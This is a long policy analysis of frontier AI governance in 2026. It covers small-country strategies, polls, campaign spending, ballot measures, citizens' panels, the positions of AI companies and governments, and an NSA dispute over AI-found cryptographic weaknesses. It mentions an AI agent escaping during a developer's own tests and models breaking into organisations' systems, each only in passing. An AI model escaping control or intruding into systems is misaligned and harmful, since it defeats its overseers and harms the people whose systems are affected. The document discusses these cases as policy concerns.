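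An official would learn from shared incident reports about dangers that her own staff could never find. California keeps its reports confidential, so she cannot count on officials there to send copies. She could pass a short law requiring companies that sell frontier models in her country to send her whatever they report elsewhere, which would add almost no work for them. She would need secure storage and a credible promise of secrecy, because a leaked report on a new hacking method could do harm, and companies would then report as little as they could.

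**Market access conditions** are stronger but riskier. Suppose a developer makes $20 million a year in profit in her country, and her new testing rules would cost it $50 million a year. It will leave. If *n* similar countries adopt the same rules, so that the developer has to comply only once, it will stay as long as

*n* × 20 > 50

Three countries are enough. The minister could also avoid most of the cost by accepting compliance with the EU's code. Even $1 million of extra paperwork would then leave the developer with $19 million. The calculation ignores that a developer might give up a profitable market to discourage other countries from copying the rule, and that the US government might retaliate on the developer's behalf. The export order against Anthropic in June also showed that Washington can cut off every foreign customer at once, whatever the minister's rules are.

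If that is too risky, she can put the same conditions into government contracts.

Treaty advocacy takes little more than diplomats' time, and small countries have been effective at it. Canada and Norway helped lead the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty changed what most armies bought and used. AI is a harder case because nearly all the activity a treaty would restrict takes place in two of the countries most likely to stay outside it. A treaty among countries that only buy AI could still commit them to identical conditions of sale, which would supply the *n* in the calculation above.

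She should begin with joint testing and the copied incident reports, because neither needs permission from Washington or Beijing. Her staff would then know which conditions are worth imposing, and she would have partners she could ask to join her in imposing them.

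## Elections, ballots and public consultation

As of early December 2026, no electorate appears to have voted directly on a safety rule for frontier models. Voters influence those rules mainly by choosing the officials who write them.

| Route | What it can do | What it had decided on AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | Give an official an argument or a warning | Nothing directly |
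| Elections | Replace the people who write the rules | Control of the next Congress, though analysts dispute how much AI contributed |
| Local ballot measures | Bind or advise a town or county | Limits on data centres, none on models |
| State initiatives | Enact a law without the legislature or governor | Nothing directly, though a proposed initiative preceded a law on children's chatbots |
| Public comment | Put objections and evidence on the record | No clear change to a frontier rule |
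| Citizens' panels | Give advice after study and discussion | Nothing binding |

### What polls can tell an official

Americans tell pollsters that they want rules on AI, but few name AI as their main reason for voting. Most of the polls that campaigns argued over in 2026 were about data centres or how much AI mattered, not the terms of a frontier safety law. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026).

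A year earlier, in spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose faster development. But Gallup didn't specify a law, threshold or cost, so supporters of SB 53, AB 1 and a federal ceiling could all cite the result.

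The details a poll gives about a bill can reverse the result. In the summer of 2024, two groups polled Californians on SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the bill's safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm caused by a lack of precautions, and found 65% in support. CalChamber, which opposed the bill, told people that it would create a new state agency, expose startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars and might drive companies away. It found 28% in support and 46% against. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so each poll largely measured reactions to its own description.

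Questions about importance vary even more. The first two results below come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The others come from *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
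| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centres mattered to your vote | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

These results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question, so its results cannot show whether voters feared dangerous models or were angry about their electricity bills.

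Safety bills have broad support but low salience, so a legislator is unlikely to lose many votes by either supporting or neglecting one. Companies and campaigners care much more than most voters, so they have more influence over the details. Small groups of voters who care intensely can matter too. Brad Carson, who leads the safety-backed campaign network Public First, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters", even if they are few. Hashim and colleagues point out that guns and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, but that people who vote on those issues alone can swing elections.

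### The campaign money

Two networks of super PACs backed opposing AI policies in 2026. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Public First wants binding rules on frontier developers, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm.

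Trackers disagree about how much was spent. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage counts $72.3 million in federal filings up to 6 November. Of that, safety groups and populist critics of the industry spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the industry side's $27.9 million. These figures cover only reported spending on federal candidates. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, so it evidently spent a good deal that the $27.9 million does not include.

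The industry-funded group Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all three, according to Gage. It spent the most in South Carolina, $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Public First backed candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If its support had been decisive, the Republicans should have done better.

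### Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner had supported the same law. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The result is therefore not a clear warning to legislators who regulate AI, although Bores had said before the vote that the spending would deter others, as Newsday (2026) reported. Lasher was also the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and a Bloomberg-backed group spent $10 million on his behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor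 Wins New York Primary*. Spending that helped Lasher totaled about $18 million, against $15 million for Bores.

The result was not a victory for Public First either. The industry advocate Adam Kovacevich told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

In November, Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco with Public First's support. He had led the June primary with 41% to Connie Chan's 29% in the preliminary count (Rodríguez, 2026, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). Writing two frontier AI bills, one of them widely attacked by the industry, did not stop him from winning in the city where many of the companies are based. His win is weaker evidence about swing districts, because his November opponent was also a Democrat. In January he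 moves from a 40-member state senate, where he could steer a bill, to the 435-member House, where he will be a newcomer.

### Did AI move votes?

Brent Buchanan, the Republican pollster who runs Cygnal, thinks AI barely mattered, since it came last among the reasons people gave. Yet when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

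Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, concluded that voters had punished Trump's party partly for supporting data centres. It linked the issue to the cost of living, the top concern in the NBC poll. It also reported, as evidence against this conclusion, that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributed this to Republicans also having turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to draw.

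Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records favouring rapid AI adoption. Judging whether those records contributed to the losses requires knowing how common they were among Republicans who kept their seats. If most Republicans in Congress had similar records, a general swing against the party would produce the same figure.

The exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) are more informative. Most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican, so party loyalty outweighed the issue for them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. That fits the evidence best, although even a small effect could have changed the result in a close seat.

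Campaigns behaved as if the issue mattered. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. A politician who expects AI to matter more in 2028 may change position now, regardless of what happened in 2026.

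### Forty-one votes on data centres

Voters decided some AI questions directly on 3 November. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states. Voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have supported it. The one exception to this opposition was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments.

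Ohio had 21 of the measures. Sunbury and three other towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and several others banned all data centres. A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the measures in other states were only advisory.

People's complaints were about power, water, land and noise. None of these measures set a test, a reporting duty or any other condition on a model. A developer refused a site in Ohio can train the same model in another state without changing its safeguards. If enough places refuse, computing becomes scarcer and progress may slow as a side effect. Goldman Sachs warned investors that moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US capacity. But an official can't accurately cite the 41 votes as a mandate for frontier safety rules, because nobody was asked about such rules.

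### A ballot threat and a law on children's chatbots

California is one of 20 states where citizens can put a law on the ballot without the legislature's help, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a bill restricting children's use of chatbots, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. A week later Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had co-sponsored the bill, filed an initiative with much of the same language.

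OpenAI responded to a ballot initiative by proposing its own, which largely repeated existing law. CalMatters reported that each initiative contained a clause under which the one with more votes would prevail. A company can therefore use the ballot defensively by offering voters a milder alternative.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their California ballot proposals. The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, limited emotionally manipulative chatbots and banned advertising aimed at children. It also included independent safety audits with reports to the attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

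Other child-safety groups complained that the sponsors had left them out. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition objected that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules that governed it. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

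The initiative appears never to have reached voters. Instead, the legislature passed SB 1119, and Newsom signed it on 10 September with OpenAI's support. According to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act can face liability.

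Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, had said in January that ideally the legislature would pass the measure instead. The outcome matches what he wanted. It is less certain that the ballot threat caused it, because the deadline for qualifying was 25 June, more than two months before the signing. OpenAI was also under pressure to settle from lawsuits and public anger.

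California's 2018 privacy law is a clearer case. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a strict initiative on the ballot and offered to withdraw it if legislators passed an acceptable bill by the deadline. They passed one unanimously, and the governor signed it the same day.

A hypothetical example shows why both sides can prefer such a deal. Suppose an initiative has a 60% chance of passing, and would cost a company $30 million to fight and another $200 million if it passed. The company expects to lose 0.6 × 200 + 30 = $150 million, so it should accept any bill that costs it less. If passing the initiative is worth 100 points to the sponsors and they count the expense of campaigning as 10, they expect to gain 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 points and should accept any bill worth more. With a 20% chance of passing, the company's expected loss falls to $70 million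 and the sponsors' expected gain to 10 points, so the sponsors will have to settle for a much weaker law.

A ballot initiative would be a poor way to regulate frontier AI safety. California's next regular ballot for initiatives is in November 2028, and legislators generally cannot amend an initiative without another public vote. A compute threshold set this way could be obsolete before anyone could change it. Sponsors could reduce the problem by including a clause that lets the legislature strengthen the law.

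### Comment periods and citizens' panels

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and it received more than 10,000 comments by the March deadline. They came from AI companies, universities, trade groups and many individuals, including writers and artists who objected to companies training models on their work. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws.

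Under the plan, published that July, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal money. This was close to what parts of the industry wanted, but the administration was already inclined to do this, so the comments may have changed nothing. The plan was not a statute, and the White House did not have to explain why it rejected a suggestion.

Comments have more force when an agency writes a binding regulation. The agency must publish a draft and respond to significant objections, and a court can strike down the rule if it does not. New York's new office for frontier AI will face a similar process when it makes rules, normally with at least 60 days for comments. Companies can pay lawyers to write detailed objections in that time, so safety groups and independent researchers will need to submit equally specific comments.

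A citizens' panel addresses a different weakness: the people who comment are rarely typical. Belgium ran one on AI in 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council of member states. Over three weekends between February and April, 60 people drawn by lot heard from experts and worked out common positions. They wanted AI to remain a tool under human control, with openness about its use and education to help people cope with it.

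The panel had almost no chance to affect the AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on the text in December 2023 and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, before the panel's final weekend. The panel's recommendations were also too general to answer a question such as when a developer must withhold a model.

Panels can do more, as one did in Ireland. A citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, a parliamentary committee considered its report, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. The assembly had a specific question to answer, and the government had promised to respond. California could give a panel the same advantages by asking it, before the main votes on AB 1, what evidence should justify shutting down a model.

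### Public consent and expert discretion

The argument for public consent is that AI can harm people who had no say in its release. For example, if a model helps someone cause a pandemic, the victims will include people who never used it. Companies have a financial interest in releasing models, and officials may want to please those companies or beat China. Public consent can also help a rule last, because the next administration will find it harder to quietly drop a rule that voters understand.

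Defenders of expert discretion reply that the public cannot judge a classified cyber test, and that publishing the test would help attackers. An emergency may also leave only hours for a decision. The SB 1047 polls support their case too, because an official can hardly follow public opinion that shifts by 37 points depending on how the bill is described.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. How likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is a technical question, but how much risk people should accept in return for its benefits is not, and a security clearance gives nobody special authority to answer it. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would have private verifiers answer both questions by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk.

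In the 1980s, American nuclear regulators separated the question of how much risk is acceptable from the question of whether a plant stays within that limit. After public comment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death. Engineers then worked out whether particular plants met it.

A similar arrangement for AI could satisfy most of both camps. Legislators, rather than experts, would set the acceptable level of risk in public, ideally after hearing from a citizens' panel. Experts would run the tests out of public view and keep dangerous details secret, but would publish which models they assessed and what they decided. In an emergency, they could act first and explain within days. Some supporters of consent already want this kind of expertise. Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One,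 for example, told Newsweek's election webinar that a dedicated federal agency should evaluate AI systems before deployment.

Legislators would have to express the limit in terms people can judge, because a small annual risk per developer adds up. If five developers each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5%. A panel could reasonably find that too high for an event that might kill millions.

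However, nobody can yet measure a frontier model's risk that precisely, so experts have more discretion than the nuclear comparison suggests. Until such measurement is possible, the public limit would have to describe what a model may do, such as giving a novice no more than minor help with a biological weapon, and leave experts to decide how to tell whether a model stays within it.

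## Where AI companies and governments disagree

By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for binding rules on frontier AI, but the White House showed little urgency about writing them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on 30 November. Similar appeals in September had not led President Trump or Congress to act quickly, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

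A company can support regulation in general and still oppose most particular bills. Companies and governments disagree about who should test a model, who should be able to stop it, and who should pay if it does harm.

### The positions compared

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy papers of five developers. The company rows in this table draw on that comparison and on later statements. Microsoft's fullest programme dates from 2023, so its row may be out of date.

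| | Who tests models | May the government block a release? | Which government decides | May rules limit the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government agencies, or testers they license | Yes, and training too | Federal, but states keep their laws unless the federal one is strict enough | Yes |
| OpenAI | CAISI, and private assessors it certifies | No, in its June blueprint | Federal, with states acting until Congress does | Yes, through shared standards |
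| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body | No general power | Federal on national security | No specific limit |
| Microsoft | A new regulator | Yes, through licences | National | Graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research |
| Meta | Government, working with companies during training | No | Federal | No |
| White House | Federal agencies, if the company volunteers | Not under the June order, but officials have used export rules | Federal | No general limit |
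| California | Developers now, outside evaluators under AB 1 | Not yet, but AB 1 would allow it | State, with any federal law as a minimum | Not yet, but SB 27 would allow it |
| European Union | Developers and outside evaluators, with checks by the AI Office | Yes | The EU | No general limit |

OpenAI's position changed a great deal during 2026. The White House's policy is officially voluntary, but in practice officials have delayed models under it.

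### Who sets the standard and who tests

By July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the US government's role.

Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which industry would fund and government would supervise. Developers would self-certify each significantly more capable model to this body before releasing it. American stockbrokers already fund a regulator of this kind. The new organization could pay specialists far more than CAISI can, but its income would come from the companies it oversees.

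OpenAI would rather build up CAISI. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match federal expertise, resources and access.

Companies also mean different things by "audit". Anthropic would assign assessors at random. Google would use established audit firms, which would at first check only whether a company had followed its own process. Illinois's law is closer to Google's proposal, and California's AB 1 is closer to Anthropic's. Meta's paper does not mention outside audits.

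### Whether a government may block a release

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a company from releasing a model commercially, or from training and using it internally, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. His condition is that officials follow a defined process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

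OpenAI's June blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation for the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

That last clause matters because CAISI is small. If it can evaluate only two models in the time allowed and five developers submit one each, three models could be released untested without anyone being at fault. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by asking Congress to fund CAISI first and to start the requirement only once CAISI has the capacity.

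On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. This makes little sense unless somebody can tell a developer that it has failed to do so.

Meta rejects review before release. Mark Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. He would instead have companies share their models with the government, and provide technical staff, while training is under way. Officials would see a model earlier than they do under the White House scheme, but would have no way to act on what they saw.

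The administration itself is divided. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Yet *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the NSA examines such models more thoroughly than the public knows. The article gives no names or dates, so outsiders can't check this.

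Other governments are also divided internally. Governor Newsom recommended a shutdown power two years after vetoing SB 1047. The European Commission can recall a model but had not decided how strictly to enforce its rules.

### Which level decides, who is liable and what is published

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states write similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national one. The national law would override state laws on frontier safety and leave states to lead on subjects such as child protection and electricity. Anthropic would accept a federal law that overrides state laws only if it met or exceeded Anthropic's own proposals. California wants to keep the power to go further than federal law. These positions don't conflict until Congress passes a law, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic could both support Illinois's law.

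On liability, OpenAI contradicted itself within a few months. In spring 2026 it backed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from many claims, but in its June blueprint it opposed "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". Google told the White House in March 2025 that a developer often cannot see how its customers use a model, and that the companies deploying it are better placed to manage the risks. That argument is reasonable for ordinary misuse, but not for an agent that escapes during the developer's own tests. Governments have not settled the matter either. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, while senators were discussing a duty of care in September 2026.

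Anthropic's disclosure proposals are the most extensive, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, though its 15-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights is three times as long as the one in the EU's code. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's September programme, would require developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. The White House did not publish its testing rules, which made it more secretive than some of the companies it was testing.

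### Whether rules may limit the pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He instead suggests slowing development with a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one, and with limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. SB 27 contains a similar waiting period but leaves its length blank, so legislators could insert his figure.

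In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A waiting period is easier to enforce than such a limit, because an inspector can check how many days have passed but has no agreed scale for comparing a superintelligent system with a person.

Meta's objection to delay applies to both plans. Amodei responds to it by proposing to combine domestic limits with stricter controls on chip exports to China, blocks on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and better protection against theft. His plan therefore depends on export controls working.

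### Why the positions differ

AI executives answer to investors, while government officials answer to voters. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. Both are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh other goals against profit but does not specify how much profit to give up.

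Each side also knows things the other doesn't. A developer sees its test results before any regulator, and it chooses which tests to run. The government has classified intelligence about who is trying to steal models and what they could do with them.

A developer also bears only part of the harm its model could cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model a month early would earn its developer $500 million and bring customers another $1 billion in benefits, but would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, which exceeds the $1.5 billion in total benefits, so the public would be better off waiting. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns. If it owns $100 billion, its expected loss is only $200 million, and an early release still looks profitable.

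Officials can make the opposite mistake and regulate too strictly, because voters will blame a minister for a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice a medicine that a rule delayed by a year.

Competition makes restraint harder even for a developer that counts the full $2 billion, because a rival may release a similar model anyway. Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking competition law. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an antitrust suit filed in September over an alleged agreement of this kind. The claims are unproven, but they give companies a practical reason to want a law, since obeying a statute is much safer than making a pact with competitors.

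Governments face the same problem with each other. Britain's business secretary worries that companies will withhold models from a country that regulates alone, and the White House worries about China.

### The NSA and the cryptography research

In early December 2026, a dispute broke out over research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

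According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei reports that the administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every company complied. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December, so the request itself is now in dispute.

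Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that they:

- had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models;
- would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries;
- were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography;
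- would move their own systems to newer encryption, which does not share these weaknesses, by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The statement doesn't announce a pause or mention a request for one. It leaves open whether the research continues and whether the NSA supervises it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement also doesn't name any affected algorithm.

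The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. This reads like a polite refusal to slow down, although a company that had stopped without saying so could have signed the same text.

Neither Faisal nor VandeHei mentions a legal order. The NSA sets security rules for the government's most sensitive systems but does not regulate private research. Trump's June order lets the NSA's director decide which models the voluntary testing scheme covers, but not what companies may study. The Commerce Department could use export rules to keep unpublished findings from foreign nationals, including a company's own staff, but the company's American researchers could carry on. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret, but only if somebody applies for a patent.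 An order against publishing mathematics would also face a serious First Amendment challenge. After similar disputes with academics in the late 1970s, the NSA settled for a voluntary system for researchers to send it their papers before publication.

Even so, it is difficult for a company to refuse a request from an agency that is both its customer and part of the government that can punish it. In June the Commerce Department had shown that it could take Anthropic's best models off the market with one letter. Around the same time, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

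The effect of the pressure is less clear. Anthropic published attacks on two other algorithms in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, but kept its methods secret in December. However, the July attacks affected no system in use, so the company might have withheld the later findings without being asked.

A pause leaves less for an adversary to steal, but it also deprives defenders of warning about what an adversary might discover independently. Whether it was a good idea depends on whether theft or independent discovery is the greater danger. Restricting access, as the companies did, protects against theft with less of a downside than a pause, provided their security holds.

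Asking for legal limits on 30 November and defending continued research on 5 December is not necessarily hypocritical. Amodei wanted a law that would bind every developer and give each a defined procedure. The reported request covered only a few companies and came with no published reasons or right of appeal.

### Do companies ask for rules that suit them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term for industry taking over regulation so that it puts private benefit ahead of public welfare. The 17 experts they interviewed worried mainly that capture would leave AI with regulation that is absent, weak or lopsided in its priorities. Sacks has the opposite worry, that strict rules will crush small competitors.

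Companies have the means to influence policy. Federal filings show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic spent $720,000 in 2024, up from $280,000, and Meta spent about $24 million. These totals cover every federal subject a company lobbied on, so much of Meta's spending had nothing to do with AI. They also leave out state lobbying and campaign money. Anthropic donated $40 million to a campaign network's non-profit arm for the 2026 elections, about 55 times what it spent on lobbying in 2024. Congress was facing heavy lobbying over AI by April 2026, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026).

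Spending shows influence but not motive. Better evidence would be whether a company:

- asks for rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals;
- supports a bill while its text can still change;
- follows the rule before the law requires it;
- asks for the same things in private as in public.

Sacks argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. A $10 million compliance bill is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and half of revenue for one earning $20 million. But SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI wants frontier rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Sacks's objection mostly doesn't apply to laws with such thresholds. These laws do leave a safety gap, because people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

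A slowdown could also preserve the current ranking of AI companies. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Whether a slowdown favors the leader depends on how the rule is written. A waiting period that applies only to models well ahead of existing ones would delay the leader first and give others time to catch up. Stricter export controls would more plainly help leading American companies, whether or not the controls improve security.

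OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September, after the legislature had passed them. The endorsements could still influence the governor's decision, but they came too late for OpenAI to risk much in the negotiations. Lehane also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", although the company did not endorse that bill in 2025.

Anthropic says it waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving future ones, and it says it delayed training its next model by about six weeks. The voluntary 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. A sincere company that fears falling behind might choose such a short wait, but so might one that wants credit while giving up little. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he doubted an earlier Anthropic appeal was "a genuine call to slow down".

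OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their positions on regulation. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critical survey, found that Anthropic basically opposed regulation beyond transparency. A year later, Amodei was asking for a power to block training. A change of position can be a sincere response to new evidence, and the incidents of summer 2026 were new evidence. Lehane gives the recent jump in capabilities as OpenAI's reason for reconsidering some of the bills.

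The charge of regulatory capture is weak against Amodei's plan as a whole, since a company seeking feeble oversight would be unlikely to propose oversight that includes resident inspectors and the power to stop its training. The charge is stronger against particular clauses in other companies' proposals, such as Google's self-certification and the deadline in OpenAI's blueprint. Even so, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) thought in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI's offer could be an acceptable minimum deal if the details were good.

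Company support may also help a bill's sponsor less than it used to. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* in October that Washington had begun to see AI leaders as a serious political liability.

An official can draft a good law without knowing what Amodei or Altman really wants. A committee chair could ask each company to submit its proposed amendments in writing, then publish them before the vote. The public could then see whether a company that called for strict rules in an essay had asked the committee to remove such rules from the bill.
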